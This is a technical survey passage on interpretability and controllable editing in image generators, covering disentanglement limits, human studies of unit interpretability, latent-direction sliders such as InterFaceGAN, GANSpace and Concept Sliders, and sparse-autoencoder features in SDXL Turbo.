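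Superposition may not explain every mixed unit. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) treats superposition as a possible cause of some of them, and questions the assumption that each concept has a single direction. Sparse autoencoders, the main attempt to undo superposition, rely on that assumption.

### Rotating a layer

If concepts correspond to directions, single units might have no special status. Some researchers had concluded that a unit in a late layer was no easier to interpret than a random combination of units. Bau and colleagues tested this with a rotation, which replaces every unit in a layer with a weighted mixture of all of them. A rotation loses no information, so the network's answers stay the same if its next step first reverses the rotation.

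Researchers applied a random rotation to the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet that classifies scenes, which turned them into mixtures of units. They then labelled each mixture as if it were a unit and counted how many different concepts had at least one match. The count fell by 80%, and smaller rotations lowered it gradually. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), an extended study, found a significant drop in both of the networks it tested.

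The original units match human concepts better than random mixtures do, probably because AlexNet replaces negative numbers with zero separately for each unit, which makes the units' own axes different from other directions. But random mixtures are a weak baseline. The experiment does not show that units match concepts better than directions found by searching, or that a named unit has only one meaning.

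The rotation also shows that a network can lose most of its nameable units without becoming less accurate, so a network's good performance does not guarantee that people can understand its units.

The networks in this test were classifiers, but progressive GANs also treat negative numbers separately for each unit, so their middle layers may have special axes too. But GANs usually draw the numbers in the latent vector from a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve. A set of independent Gaussian numbers with the same spread has no special axes, because rotating it doesn't change its distribution.

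### Why data cannot fix the axes

Many researchers have tried to train models so that each latent number controls one property of the picture, without labelling those properties in the training data. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that training on pictures alone cannot achieve this in general.

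Suppose a program draws doors from two independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The first, z₁, sets the door's width, and the second, z₂, sets its brightness. Rotating the pair by 45 degrees gives two new numbers:

u₁ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

u₂ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2

Each has mean 0 and variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1. Their covariance, which measures whether they vary together, is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. Because they are Gaussian, zero covariance makes them independent. The new numbers therefore have the same distribution as the old ones.

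A second program can start from u₁ and u₂, recover the width as (u₁ + u₂)/√2 and the brightness as (u₂ − u₁)/√2, and then draw the door. It produces each door exactly as often as the first program does. But a slider that raises u₁ by 1 increases the door's width by 0.71 and also reduces its brightness by 0.71.

Nobody could tell from the doors which program drew them. A learning method that recovers width and brightness has disentangled the first program's numbers, but each of its outputs is a mixture of the second program's numbers. People find width a more natural property than "wider and darker", but nothing in the pictures reflects that preference.

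The theorem extends beyond the example to any set of two or more independent latent numbers with a probability density, whether or not they are Gaussian. There are always infinitely many ways to transform them so that every new number depends on every old one while the overall distribution stays the same. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), by the same researchers, notes that even an infinite supply of pictures would not help.

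The theorem is about arbitrary data, so it doesn't rule out success on real pictures, which have structure. Every learning method tends toward some solutions over others, and if those tendencies happen to fit the structure of the pictures, the method may still find width and brightness. Locatello and colleagues call such tendencies inductive biases, and they ran a large experiment to test how well existing ones work.

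The researchers trained more than 12,000 variational autoencoders, which compress a picture into a few numbers (here ten) and generate a picture from them. They compared six training methods designed to encourage disentanglement, each at six strengths and with 50 random starting points. The seven sets of pictures showed simple objects such as coloured shapes and cars. They knew the true properties of every picture, so they could measure disentanglement directly, using six different metrics.

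The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in the scores. Method and strength together explained 59%, and the random starting point accounted for the rest. A run with poor settings could therefore score higher than one with good settings if it had a more favorable starting point.

Finding the lucky runs without labels was just as difficult. None of the quantities that a developer can compute without knowing the true properties reliably identified the good models. Reusing settings that had worked elsewhere helped only a little. With the same pictures and the same measure, settings that had scored best in one run did at least as well as a randomly chosen model 80.7% of the time. This fell to 59.3% with different pictures, and to 54.9% when the measure also changed, which is not much better than picking at random.

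These results apply directly to generative models, although the pictures were far simpler than photographs of churches. A designer who trains ten such models on unlabelled pictures may well get one with excellent sliders, but the only dependable way to find it is to try them all. Locatello and colleagues did not test whether people understood the models. Their main advice was to be open about the role of supervision, meaning information from outside the pictures about which properties matter.

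### Building the concepts in

In *Concept Bottleneck Generative Models*, Ismail, Adebayo and colleagues (2024) fully adopted this approach. They supplied the concepts to the generator during training and reserved part of the network for each one. Adebayo works at Guide Labs, the maker of Clarity.

The extra layer, called a concept bottleneck, works as follows:

1. The earlier part of the generator produces a list of numbers.
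2. For each concept, such as "smiling", a small network turns this list into two new ones. One represents the concept being present and the other represents it being absent.
3. Another small network looks at both lists and estimates the probability p that the concept is present.
4. The layer mixes the two lists: p × present + (1 − p) × absent.
5. A separate network produces one more list for everything that has no named concept, such as the background.
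6. The rest of the generator makes the picture from all these lists together.

Suppose the "present" list for smiling is (1, 0), the "absent" list is (0, 1), and p is 0.2. The layer then passes on (0.2, 0.8). To add a smile, the user sets p to 1, and the layer passes on (1, 0). The user can also read p as a gauge of smiling.

Training minimises a sum of three penalties, or losses:

total loss = task loss + α × concept loss + β × orthogonality loss

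The task loss is the usual one for that type of generator. The concept loss compares p with a human label and equals −log p if the concept is present and −log(1 − p) if it is absent. For a smiling face, an estimate of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 and an estimate of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.3. The orthogonality loss is the average overlap between each concept's list and the list for everything else. Without it, the generator could encode the smile in the unnamed list as well, and produce a smile regardless of the user's setting. The constants α and β weight the last two losses.

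To test control, Ismail and colleagues collected 1,000 generated pictures per concept in which a classifier did not detect that concept. They then switched the concept on and measured how often the classifier detected it. The table compares the results for small pictures of celebrities' faces with those of the best conventional method for each type of model.

| Type of model | 8 concepts: bottleneck | 8 concepts: best alternative | 40 concepts: bottleneck | 40 concepts: best alternative |
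|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN | 25.6% | 9.2% | 23.1% | 2.9% |
| Diffusion model | 13.8% | 7.2% | 12.6% | 5.4% |
| Variational autoencoder | 16.3% | 5.9% | 15.5% | 5.3% |

The bottleneck improved control in every case, and adding more concepts hardly reduced it. The results are still poor in absolute terms, since even the best model failed to produce the requested concept about three times out of four on average. Success also varied widely between concepts. The GAN with the bottleneck succeeded 53.7% of the time for "male" but only 8.2% of the time for "mouth open", where an older method reached 13.5%. The test also measures only whether the requested concept appears, so a slider that added a smile and also changed the person's age would pass.

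Picture quality barely suffered. The Fréchet Inception Distance, where lower is better, rose from 9.0 to 9.1 for a GAN and from 9.1 to 9.3 for a diffusion model. All three additions improved control, as the GAN's 25.6% fell to 11.0% without the concept loss, 19.9% without the orthogonality loss and 16.5% without the list for unnamed concepts. Removing that list also raised the distance to 44.1, so the named concepts alone could not produce a good face. Users therefore get labelled controls for only the part of the picture that the named concepts cover, and the rest is as hard to interpret as before.

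The main drawback is that someone has to choose the concepts before training and label them in the training pictures, although the GAN did equally well when only about 20% of the pictures had labels. Mistakes in the labels also carry over to the controls. When the researchers deliberately swapped the labels for Van Gogh and Thomas Kinkade, each painter's control produced the other's style. They present this as an advantage for debugging, because an expert can trace the fault to the training data, but an ordinary user would just have a control with the wrong name.

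### Whether people can read a unit's pictures

Researchers and interfaces often explain a unit by showing pictures that activate it strongly. These can be photographs or synthetic images, which a program makes by starting from noise and adjusting the pixels until the unit is as active as possible. Both can create an interpretability illusion, in which an explanation looks clear but does not describe how the unit usually behaves. For example, Bau and colleagues' supposed sofa unit was more often active on ceilings.

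One way to test whether people understand a unit is to ask them to predict its activation. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues did this with units from InceptionV1 in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021). Participants studied nine pictures that strongly activated a unit. They then saw two copies of another photograph that strongly activated it, each with a grey or coloured square hiding a different part, and chose the copy that would activate the unit more. Someone who knows that a unit responds to dogs' eyes should be able to tell that covering the eyes lowers its activation more than covering the tail.

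The study recruited 323 online workers for a test on which random guessing would score 50%. Workers who saw synthetic images were right 68% of the time, compared with 66% to 67% for those who saw photographs or other kinds of example. Workers who saw no examples were still right 60% of the time, presumably because they guessed that the most prominent object mattered. The examples therefore added at most eight percentage points. Two of the researchers took the test as experts and did only slightly better than the workers.

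Results from a second type of test seem more encouraging. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested 767 units from nine networks on more than 1,900 people. Participants saw nine pictures that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then decided which of two new photographs would activate it more. With photographs as examples, they were right about 80% of the time. Synthetic images were less helpful for every network, and neither larger networks nor larger training sets made units easier to understand.

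The 80% figure comes from the easiest version of the test, in which the two new photographs were among the most extreme in the collection. For two of the networks, the researchers repeated the test with slightly less extreme photographs, at the 99th percentile of activation. Accuracy fell sharply when the examples were photographs and came close to chance when they were synthetic images. The activations tapered off smoothly, with no sign of a separate group of extreme cases, so it was fair to show people extreme examples and test them on less extreme ones. People had learned what the unit's extremes looked like, but this told them little about the less extreme pictures that users of an interface would mostly encounter.

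In the easy version, people can also get some answers right without knowing what a unit responds to. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test but replaced the strongly activating examples with pictures from the middle of the unit's range, which carry almost no information about it. People should have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for the network ResNet-50 and 53.6% for the network ViT-B/32. They could still see the weakly activating pictures, so if those showed corn, for example, they could rule out a new photograph of corn. ResNet-50 had originally beaten ViT-B/32 by 83% to 80%, but ViT-B/32 comes out ahead when each network's score is measured from its baseline in the repeated test.

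The same flaw probably affects attempts to automate the test. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel replaced the participants with a program that measures how similar two pictures look. Its scores for individual units correlated at 0.80 with human results, about as high as the noise in the human data allows. A new experiment with 236 people confirmed that units the program rated as hard were also hard for people. The researchers then scored more than 70 million units in 835 image networks and found that more accurate networks tended to have less understandable units. But a unit's score also rises when a picture looks unlike the weakly activating examples, so the program can succeed by elimination too.

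Colin and colleagues designed two tests without this shortcut. In one, people looked at pictures explaining a feature and clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph. In the other, people described the feature in their own words and rated their confidence. The features came from sparse autoencoders trained on six image networks, so the tests also measured how well people understand units after an attempt to separate mixed concepts. Colin and colleagues analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

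Each click was scored on a scale where 50 means chance and 100 means the most active point in the picture. The median was 86 for a network trained to classify labelled photographs. Four newer networks of similar size, trained on broader tasks, scored between 71 and 80. Features that were active in small, compact areas were easier to understand. People scored well above chance for every network, which is better than expected from the earlier tests, but the scores depend on heat maps that only approximate where a feature is active.

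People's confidence was a poor guide to their understanding. They felt most confident about the features of DINOv2, one of the newer networks, but it had the lowest click score of the six, and people agreed least about what its features meant. Designers who choose labels by asking people whether an explanation seems clear may therefore choose incorrect explanations.

All these human tests used networks that classify or encode pictures, and the participants could only look at examples. Someone using a generator can also switch a unit on and see what changes. This may correct a wrong first impression or create another, because the same unit can add a door to a wall but nothing to the sky.

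## Turning directions in latent space into sliders

A designer can make an age slider from any direction in latent space that makes faces look older as the latent vector moves along it, even if no single unit represents age. Some methods for finding directions start from a named attribute, so the slider already has a label. Others produce unnamed directions, and someone has to look at their effects and name them.

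### Starting from a label

Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *InterFaceGAN*, began with five named attributes: age, gender, smile, glasses and head pose. They trained an attribute classifier on labelled photographs of celebrities and used it to score 500,000 faces from a progressive GAN. For each attribute they then did the following:

1. They kept the latent vectors of the 10,000 faces with the highest scores and the 10,000 with the lowest.
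2. They trained a linear classifier (a support vector machine) on 70% of these to separate the two groups, using only the latent vectors. A linear classifier puts a flat boundary between the groups. With two latent numbers it would be a straight line.
3. They took the arrow of length 1 perpendicular to the boundary, which mathematicians call its normal vector.

The slider adds a multiple of the normal vector n to the latent vector z:

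edited latent vector = z + α × n

Here α is the slider's position. Each slider is named after its attribute, so nobody has to interpret the direction. But a slider can exist only for an attribute that has a classifier.

The boundaries correctly classified over 95% of the held-out extreme faces and over 75% of the other 480,000. The dot product of z and n gives the distance from the boundary, and the method assumes that the attribute's score rises in proportion to this distance. That assumption holds only over a limited range. Almost every random latent vector lies within 5 units of any such boundary, and when Shen and colleagues moved a face too far along the gender direction, it no longer looked like the same person.

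The method can also find a direction for picture quality. The researchers labelled 4,000 flawed pictures by hand, trained a boundary between flawed and good pictures, and repaired some faces by moving them towards the good side. Bau and colleagues had repaired pictures by switching off particular units, whereas this slider changes only the input.

### Why one slider moves other attributes

To see what each slider did, Shen and colleagues moved 2,000 faces along each direction and scored them again. The table shows the average changes for three of the sliders.

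| Slider | Change in "male" score | Change in "old" score | Change in "glasses" score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.59 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Age | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| Glasses | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.24 |

The glasses slider changed apparent gender more than it changed the glasses. Researchers call such sliders entangled. In the training photographs, older men are more likely to wear glasses, and the generated faces have nearly the same correlations between gender, age and glasses. The faces with the highest glasses scores therefore include many older men. A boundary between those faces and the rest partly separates old from young and men from women, so its normal vector points partly towards "old" and "male".

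The proposed fix is to remove from one direction the part that lies along another. Suppose a generator has only two latent numbers, its age direction is n₁ = (0.8, 0.6) and its gender direction is n₂ = (1, 0). Multiplying the two entry by entry and adding gives 0.8, which measures how much they overlap. The program subtracts that much of the gender direction:

n₁ − 0.8 × n₂ = (0.8, 0.6) − (0.8, 0) = (0, 0.6)

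The next table assumes that each score rises by 1 for every unit moved along its own direction.

| Move | Change in latent vector | Distance moved | Change in age score | Change in gender score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original age direction | (0.8, 0.6) | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Projected direction | (0, 0.6) | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Projected direction × 2.78 | (0, 1.67) | 1.67 | 1 | 0 |

The projected slider doesn't change gender, but the latent vector has to move 67% further to make the face equally old. If the overlap were 0.99 instead of 0.8, it would have to move about seven times as far, beyond the range in which nearly all random latent vectors lie. The user would then avoid changing the face's gender but risk turning it into a different person's face. If the two directions are identical, the subtraction leaves no direction to move along.

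The fix also protects only the attributes someone has listed, and each one needs its own direction. When Shen and colleagues edited one face while protecting two attributes, the hair blended into the background. They suggest that also protecting the background might have prevented this.

Attributes can be entangled even when their directions barely overlap. StyleGAN, a successor to the progressive GAN, first converts the latent vector into 512 intermediate numbers and feeds these to every layer. In the space of these numbers, the directions for the five attributes are almost perpendicular, so projection barely changes them. Ageing a face could still add glasses, presumably because the later layers turn a change in one direction into a change in both attributes.

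### Directions without labels

*GANSpace* (Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues, 2020) finds directions without using attributes or classifiers. It uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which a cloud of points is most spread out, then the most spread-out direction perpendicular to it, and so on. Random latent vectors have the same spread in every direction, so running PCA on them directly would find nothing useful. *GANSpace* instead converts a million of them into StyleGAN's intermediate numbers, which vary more in some directions than in others, and runs PCA on those. This produces 512 directions in order of spread, and the computation took two minutes on a good desktop computer.

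BigGAN has no intermediate latent vector like StyleGAN's. "GANSpace: Discovering Interpretable GAN Controls" therefore applies PCA to the activations of an early BigGAN layer, then estimates which latent directions produce the changes that PCA found.

The first 20 or so components contained all the large changes in viewpoint and shape, and later ones changed colours and details. Many components still changed several things at once. In a StyleGAN2 face generator, for example, the second component turned the head and also changed apparent gender. Applying the change only to the first three layers gave a purer rotation. The GANSpace interface has a slider for each component and a setting for the first and last layer it affects. Users can name a slider once they have seen what it does.

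SeFa, the method Shen and Zhou (2020) introduced in *Closed-Form Factorization of Latent Semantics in GANs*, also needs no samples. It uses only the weights in the generator's first step, which multiplies the latent vector by a table of weights A and adds a constant. Moving the latent vector by n changes the result by A × n, whatever the starting picture. SeFa finds the directions of length 1 for which this change is largest. These are the eigenvectors of AᵀA with the largest eigenvalues, and finding them takes less than a second.

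Suppose the first step turns two latent numbers into two outputs. One output is twice the first number plus the second, and the other is the first number plus twice the second. Moving by (1, 0) changes the outputs by (2, 1), which has a length of 2.24. Moving by (0.71, 0.71) gives a change of length 3, the largest possible for a move of length 1, and moving by (0.71, −0.71) gives a change of length 1. SeFa would rank (0.71, 0.71) first.

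A large change in the first step may not be one that people care about. SeFa found directions for hair colour, hairstyle and brightness, which InterFaceGAN had no classifiers for, but none for glasses, because glasses change too little of the picture. Its "gender" and "glasses" sliders appear to be the same slider, since their published scores are identical (0.55 for male, 0.46 for old and 0.09 for glasses).

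The two unsupervised methods are closely related. *OptGAN* (2022) shows that SeFa is approximately PCA on the generator's weights, while GANSpace applies PCA to latent vectors. When Shen and Zhou asked people which method changed a particular attribute better, across 2,000 edits, they chose SeFa 59% of the time and GANSpace 41%.

Locatello and colleagues showed that unlabelled data cannot in general single out the axes people would choose, and this limit applies to both methods. PCA finds what varies most, and features that vary together in the training pictures tend to share a slider. When Härkönen and colleagues made a car sportier, the background turned into open road, while family cars appeared in woods or city streets, perhaps because advertisers photograph cars that way. Turning a dog's head often opened its mouth. Some sliders had no effect on certain pictures, just as GANPaint's door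 button did nothing in the sky. "Wrinkles" aged adults but had no significant effect on a child, and "lipstick" had little or no effect on faces that looked male.

### Back to single units

StyleGAN2, a later version of StyleGAN, converts its intermediate numbers into a separate strength setting for each unit. Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020) found in *StyleSpace Analysis* that these settings make better sliders than the earlier numbers. On a measure of disentanglement from 0 to 1, the raw latent numbers scored 0.31, the intermediate numbers 0.54 and the unit settings 0.75. Changing one setting affects a single unit, rather than a whole layer or several, as changing an intermediate number does.

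A generator of large face images has 6,048 such settings, plus 3,040 that affect only colour, so users still need a way to find the useful ones. Wu and colleagues offer two search methods. One resembles GAN Dissection, but compares a region of the picture, such as the hair, with the pixels that change when a setting changes. This method found 1,871 settings with a consistently local effect in the face generator, but only 421 in a bedroom generator.

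The other search starts with 10 to 30 pictures that show the desired attribute, such as grey hair. For each setting, the program measures how far these pictures lie from the average of all pictures, then divides the mean difference by its standard deviation. If the grey-haired faces differ from the average by a mean of 2 on one setting, with a standard deviation of 0.5, the score is 4. A setting with the same mean difference but a standard deviation of 2 scores 1, because the grey-haired faces vary more on it. The person who picks the examples names the attribute, and then has to check that the highest-scoring settings change it.

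Using 1,000 examples per attribute, the researchers found at least one clean single-unit control for 16 of 26 attributes, including smiling, grey hair and lipstick. They found none for the other ten, which included "young", "chubby" and "high cheekbones". Age involves wrinkles, grey hair and glasses, each of which had its own control, so a slider for "young" has to combine several units. The researchers compared their controls with InterFaceGAN and GANSpace sliders on three attributes (gender, grey hair and lipstick), and their controls changed other attributes less.

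That comparison relied on classifiers with biases of their own. The lipstick classifier, for example, could miss lipstick on a man because the people wearing it in the training photographs were mostly women. Wu and colleagues reduced the problem by measuring changes in the classifiers' scores instead of their yes-or-no answers.

### Sliders for diffusion models

A diffusion model starts from noise that contains far more numbers than a GAN's latent vector, and researchers have found it harder to get clean directions there. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Sliders*, put the slider in the model's weights instead. The direction is then a set of changes to the weights in fixed proportions:

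new weights = original weights + α × B × A

A and B are two small tables of numbers, together called a low-rank adaptor, or LoRA. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, but the smallest possible adaptor for it has only 2,000 numbers. The user changes α without changing the original weights.

To make a slider for age, the designer writes three prompts, such as "person", "old person" and "young person". Training adjusts the adaptor so that the model's noise estimate for the plain prompt approaches this target:

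target = estimate for "person" + η × (estimate for "old person" − estimate for "young person")

The constant η sets the strength. If η is 1 and the three estimates at one point of the picture are 0.5, 0.7 and 0.4, the target is 0.8. The prompt "person" produces older people when the finished slider is turned up.

A single pair of prompts can introduce unwanted differences, because the model's typical old person may also differ in gender or race from its typical young person. Gandikota and colleagues therefore add up the differences from several pairs, each of which names the same race for the old and the young person. In a test on 2,500 images, editing age changed apparent race or gender at a rate of 0.10, compared with 0.36 without the extra pairs. Like the projection for GANs, this method protects only the attributes the designer listed, and it did not remove all interference.

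The researchers also made sliders from pairs of pictures, for properties that are hard to put into words. They took single units from a StyleGAN face generator, such as one that changes the cheekbones, made pictures with each unit turned up and down, and trained a slider for a diffusion model on the pairs. This method can transfer a control found inside one model to another with a different structure.

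Online workers judged the results in two studies. In one, they found the hands distorted in 62% of 150 ordinary pictures and in 22% of 150 pictures made with a "fix hands" slider. In the other, they judged pictures made with a general "repair" slider more realistic in 80.39% of comparisons. The Fréchet Inception Distance, however, improved when the researchers moved the repair slider in the direction that people liked less. As in the test of Bau and colleagues' photo editor, the raters judged finished pictures without using the controls.

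Later papers still often refer to Concept Sliders. *CASL* (2026) uses it as a baseline for image editing, and *FreeSliders* (2025) offers training-free sliders for images, audio and video. *LoRA Direction Extraction for Controllable Light Toggling in FLUX.1 Kontext* (2026) trains one adaptor that turns on the lights in a scene at a positive setting and turns them off at a negative one.

### Discovering sliders from a single prompt

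Concept Sliders can only offer what the designer has already thought of. Gandikota, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SliderSpace*, applied the idea behind GANSpace to diffusion models to find sliders that nobody has asked for. The user supplies only a prompt, such as "picture of a monster", and the program does the rest:

1. It generates about 5,000 pictures from the prompt, each from different noise.
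2. It converts each picture into a list of numbers with CLIP, a separate network that gives similar lists to pictures with similar content.
3. It runs PCA on the lists to find the main ways in which the pictures differ.
4. It trains one adaptor for each component, so that turning up the slider moves a picture's CLIP list in that component's direction.

The training loss in the last step is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the slider's actual change to the list and the desired direction. If the slider changes the list by (3, 4) and the desired direction is (1, 0), the cosine is 3/5 and the loss is 0.4. A change of (5, 0) would give a loss of 0. Finding 64 sliders took under two hours on one high-end graphics processor.

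The components are perpendicular in CLIP's embedding space, but people may not see them as separate properties. Gandikota and colleagues acknowledge that CLIP may also miss differences that matter in a particular culture or art form.

In the user studies, online workers compared two grids of pictures. The table shows how often they preferred the one made with SliderSpace. The first three rows cover ordinary subjects and the last three art styles.

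| Alternative to SliderSpace | More diverse | More useful | More creative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model without sliders | 72.4% | 66.0% | 68.1% |
| Same model with help from a language model | 62.5% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Slower, original version of the model | 65.3% | 61.2% | 59.2% |
| Prompts with real artists' names | 54% | 63% | not asked |
| Prompts with styles listed by language models | 73% | 67% | not asked |
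| Generic art prompts | 87% | 88% | not asked |

The near-tie with real artists' names is the most impressive result for diversity, because volunteers had compiled that list of 4,388 artists by hand. But each SliderSpace picture in the art study came from three sliders switched on at random, so the preferences show that the sliders widen the range of pictures, not whether a person could use one to get a picture they had in mind.

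### Who names a slider

GANSpace, SeFa and SliderSpace produce sliders without names. SliderSpace then uses a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to label each slider by describing the difference between pairs of pictures made with the slider low and high. The user studies did not test whether people agreed with the labels.

Some sliders have no good name. Ten annotators examined the 50 strongest SeFa directions for the late layers of a generator of street scenes. They probably found that 36 directions changed the picture obviously, but only 15 did so in a meaningful way. The published caption gives the two counts in the opposite order, which would mean that more directions were meaningful than had an obvious effect.

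Other sliders could have several names. Härkönen and colleagues found a BigGAN direction that makes pictures bluer, which can look like winter for one kind of subject and like night for another. Two people who tried it on different pictures could reasonably label it "winter" and "night", and each label would mislead the other person. In Wu and colleagues' face generator, the same setting ranked first in the searches for black hair and for blond hair, so "hair colour" would describe it better than "black hair" or "blond hair".

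Conversely, people use one word for different changes. GANzilla, a tool in which users search for directions themselves, provides evidence of this.

### Letting users find their own directions

*GANzilla* (Evirgen and Chen, 2022) is a tool built on StyleGAN2's unit settings. The user can first paint over part of a face, such as the mouth. The program then generates many random directions, applies each one to a face, sorts the results into about six groups and shows one picture from each. The user selects the promising groups, and the program mixes their directions to make new ones, which it groups again. At any point the user can try a direction on other faces with a slider.

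Twelve people from a university, eleven of whom had programming experience, tested the tool. In one set of tasks, they had to reproduce a given edit, and in 33 of 36 attempts their result was closer to the target than all but a few of 1,000 random edits. The search clearly worked, although random edits are a weak baseline because nobody would choose a direction at random. Attempts took just over seven minutes on average.

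In the other tasks, the researchers asked participants to make faces look old, happy or surprised. A computer program estimated that the "old" faces were on average 10 years older than the originals. Participants rated their own success at about 6 out of 7, although the directions they chose for the same word varied widely. A ready-made slider labelled "happy" would have matched some participants' idea of happy better than others'. The label matters less in GANzilla, because users choose a direction by looking at its effect.

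Participants rated trying a direction on several faces as the most useful part of the tool, at 6.67 out of 7. Many set the slider to negative values to see the reverse effect, which helped them understand what the direction did. Painting over a region was less reliable, because other parts of the face sometimes changed. One participant noticed that making a face look happier also changed its skin tone.

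*GANravel* (Evirgen and Chen, 2023) lets users correct such side effects. The user picks example pictures with and without an attribute, and the program takes the difference between the two groups' averages as the direction. Suppose three faces with glasses are 60, 60 and 30 years old, and the faces without glasses are 40 on average. The faces with glasses have an average age of 50, so the slider adds about ten years along with the glasses. If the user gives the youngest face four times the weight of the others, the average falls to (60 + 60 + 4 × 30)/6 = 40, and the age difference disappears. Users adjust the weights with plus and minus buttons on the pictures, can hover over a picture to see its weight, and check the effect on test faces.

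For smaller side effects, such as a mouth that closes when glasses appear, the user paints over the affected area. The program then weakens the direction's effect on units whose maps overlap the painted area, or strengthens it if the user wants to keep the change there.

Two studies with 16 participants each tested GANravel. In the first, participants made sliders for glasses, smiles, age, lipstick, eye size and curly hair. Their directions for glasses, smiles and age had fewer side effects than those from existing methods, as measured by attribute classifiers and by how well the edit preserved the person's identity. Directions improved as participants kept adjusting them, and participants' own sense of success agreed with the measurements. In the second study, participants used GANravel to clean up directions they had found with GANzilla, and made dog memes with them.

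## Sparse features of diffusion models as editing controls

Each Concept Slider needs its own training run and acts on the whole picture. One training run of a sparse autoencoder produces thousands of candidate controls, and a user can apply any of them to part of a picture, much as in GANPaint. These controls are directions in a layer's activations, whereas GANPaint's buttons turn units on or off, and units often mix several concepts because of superposition.

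### How a sparse autoencoder learns its features

An ordinary autoencoder is trained to compress its input into a short list of numbers and restore the input from that list. A sparse autoencoder's list is usually longer than the input, but only a few of its numbers can be nonzero at a time. *Position* (2025), which argues for using sparse autoencoders to discover unknown concepts, reports that early versions worked directly on small images and learned features such as edges.

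Recent versions take a model's activations as input. In a diffusion model, each input is usually the list of numbers for one position in the image, at one layer and one denoising step.

1. The encoder multiplies the input by a table of weights and adds a constant to each result. This gives one total for every feature in the dictionary.
2. The program keeps the k highest totals, where k is a number the designer chose, and sets the others to zero, along with any negative ones. The numbers that remain are the features' coefficients.
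3. The decoder stores a direction for each feature, which is a list of numbers as long as the input. It multiplies each direction by its coefficient and adds up the results.
4. Training adjusts both parts to reduce the reconstruction loss, the sum of the squared differences between the input and the decoder's output.

Some versions have no fixed k and add a penalty to the loss instead:

loss = sum of squared differences + λ × sum of coefficients

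A higher λ pushes more of the coefficients to zero.

The hypothetical layer of two units stores a tree as (0.87, 0.5), a dome as (−0.87, 0.5) and a door as (0, −1). In this example, a sparse autoencoder has learned exactly these three directions, uses the same numbers in its encoder, and has k = 2.

| Content | Activations | Totals (tree, dome, door) | Coefficients | Reconstruction | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
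| Tree | (0.87, 0.5) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 | (0.87, 0.5) | 0 |
| Door | (0, −1) | −0.5, −0.5, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | (0, −1) | 0 |
| Tree and dome | (0, 1) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | (0, 0.5) | 0.25 |

The sparse autoencoder recovers single objects exactly. When the tree and dome appear together, it detects both, but at half strength, so the reconstruction is wrong. Training rewards only accurate reconstruction from a few features, and nothing in the loss refers to trees or doors, so someone has to check afterwards whether the features match anything people recognise.

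### Adding a feature under a brush

Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *One-Step is Enough*, applied the method to SDXL Turbo, a fast version of the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion XL that needs one to four steps per picture. Its layers are grouped into blocks, and each block adds an update to the activations it receives. In the blocks they studied, the picture is represented as a 16 by 16 grid, and the update at each position is a list of 1,280 numbers. Each of these blocks has its own dictionary of 5,120 features.

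To edit a picture, the program changes the block's update wherever the user has painted:

new update = old update + strength × the feature's direction

In the two-unit example, a user might paint the door feature at a strength of 2 over the lower half of a picture.

| Position | Painted | Before | After | Coefficients after (tree, dome, door) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper left (tree) | No | (0.87, 0.5) | (0.87, 0.5) | 1, 0, 0 |
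| Lower left (tree) | Yes | (0.87, 0.5) | (0.87, −1.5) | 0, 0, 1.5 |
| Lower right (empty) | Yes | (0, 0) | (0, −2) | 0, 0, 2 |

The tree at the lower left has disappeared because the door's direction partly opposes the tree's. Such interference is usually much weaker in a list of 1,280 numbers.

The program could instead raise the door's coefficient and let the decoder rebuild the update. Surkov and colleagues avoided this because the decoder loses information. With ten features per position, the dictionary for one block captured only 74% of the variance in its updates. Adding the direction to the original update keeps the information the decoder would lose.

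### What the blocks of SDXL Turbo contribute

SDXL Turbo has 11 blocks that bring in information from the prompt. The researchers switched off each block in turn and chose the four that had the largest visible effect on the image. They trained a sparse autoencoder for each of the four on 1.5 million images generated in one step. They then strengthened features and measured how much the pixels changed, on a scale up to 765.

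| Block | Apparent role | Change where the feature is active | Change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 | Composition | 128.9 | 105.6 |
| mid.0 | Unclear, more abstract | 59.9 | 29.8 |
| up.0.0 | Local detail | 88.6 | 37.1 |
| up.0.1 | Colour, texture and style | 98.9 | 34.7 |

(The published caption swaps the last two columns, which would contradict the accompanying text.) A feature from the composition block changes the rest of the picture almost as much as the area where it is active. Features from the detail and style blocks are better suited to a brush.

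To compare features with single units, Surkov and colleagues generated pairs of pictures from the same noise and nearly identical prompts, such as one of a pig and one of a bunny. A segmentation program outlined both animals. They then generated the bunny again, adding the features most characteristic of the pig and subtracting those most characteristic of the bunny. They measured how well the result matched the pig prompt and how much it differed from the original picture.

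The test covered 296 pairs and nine kinds of edit. For a given amount of change to the picture, features came closer to the requested edit than units did in every category except deleting objects, where the object often reappeared elsewhere. Features also beat a strong baseline that transferred all the activations inside the outline without decomposing them, but the results became more like the baseline's as the researchers transferred more features. The benefit of the dictionary is therefore that it makes it possible to transfer only a few features.

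The style block supplied most of the features for changing colour, material, background and style, and the detail block supplied most of the rest. The composition block had a strong effect in manual edits but supplied few features here, perhaps because the paired pictures already had similar compositions.

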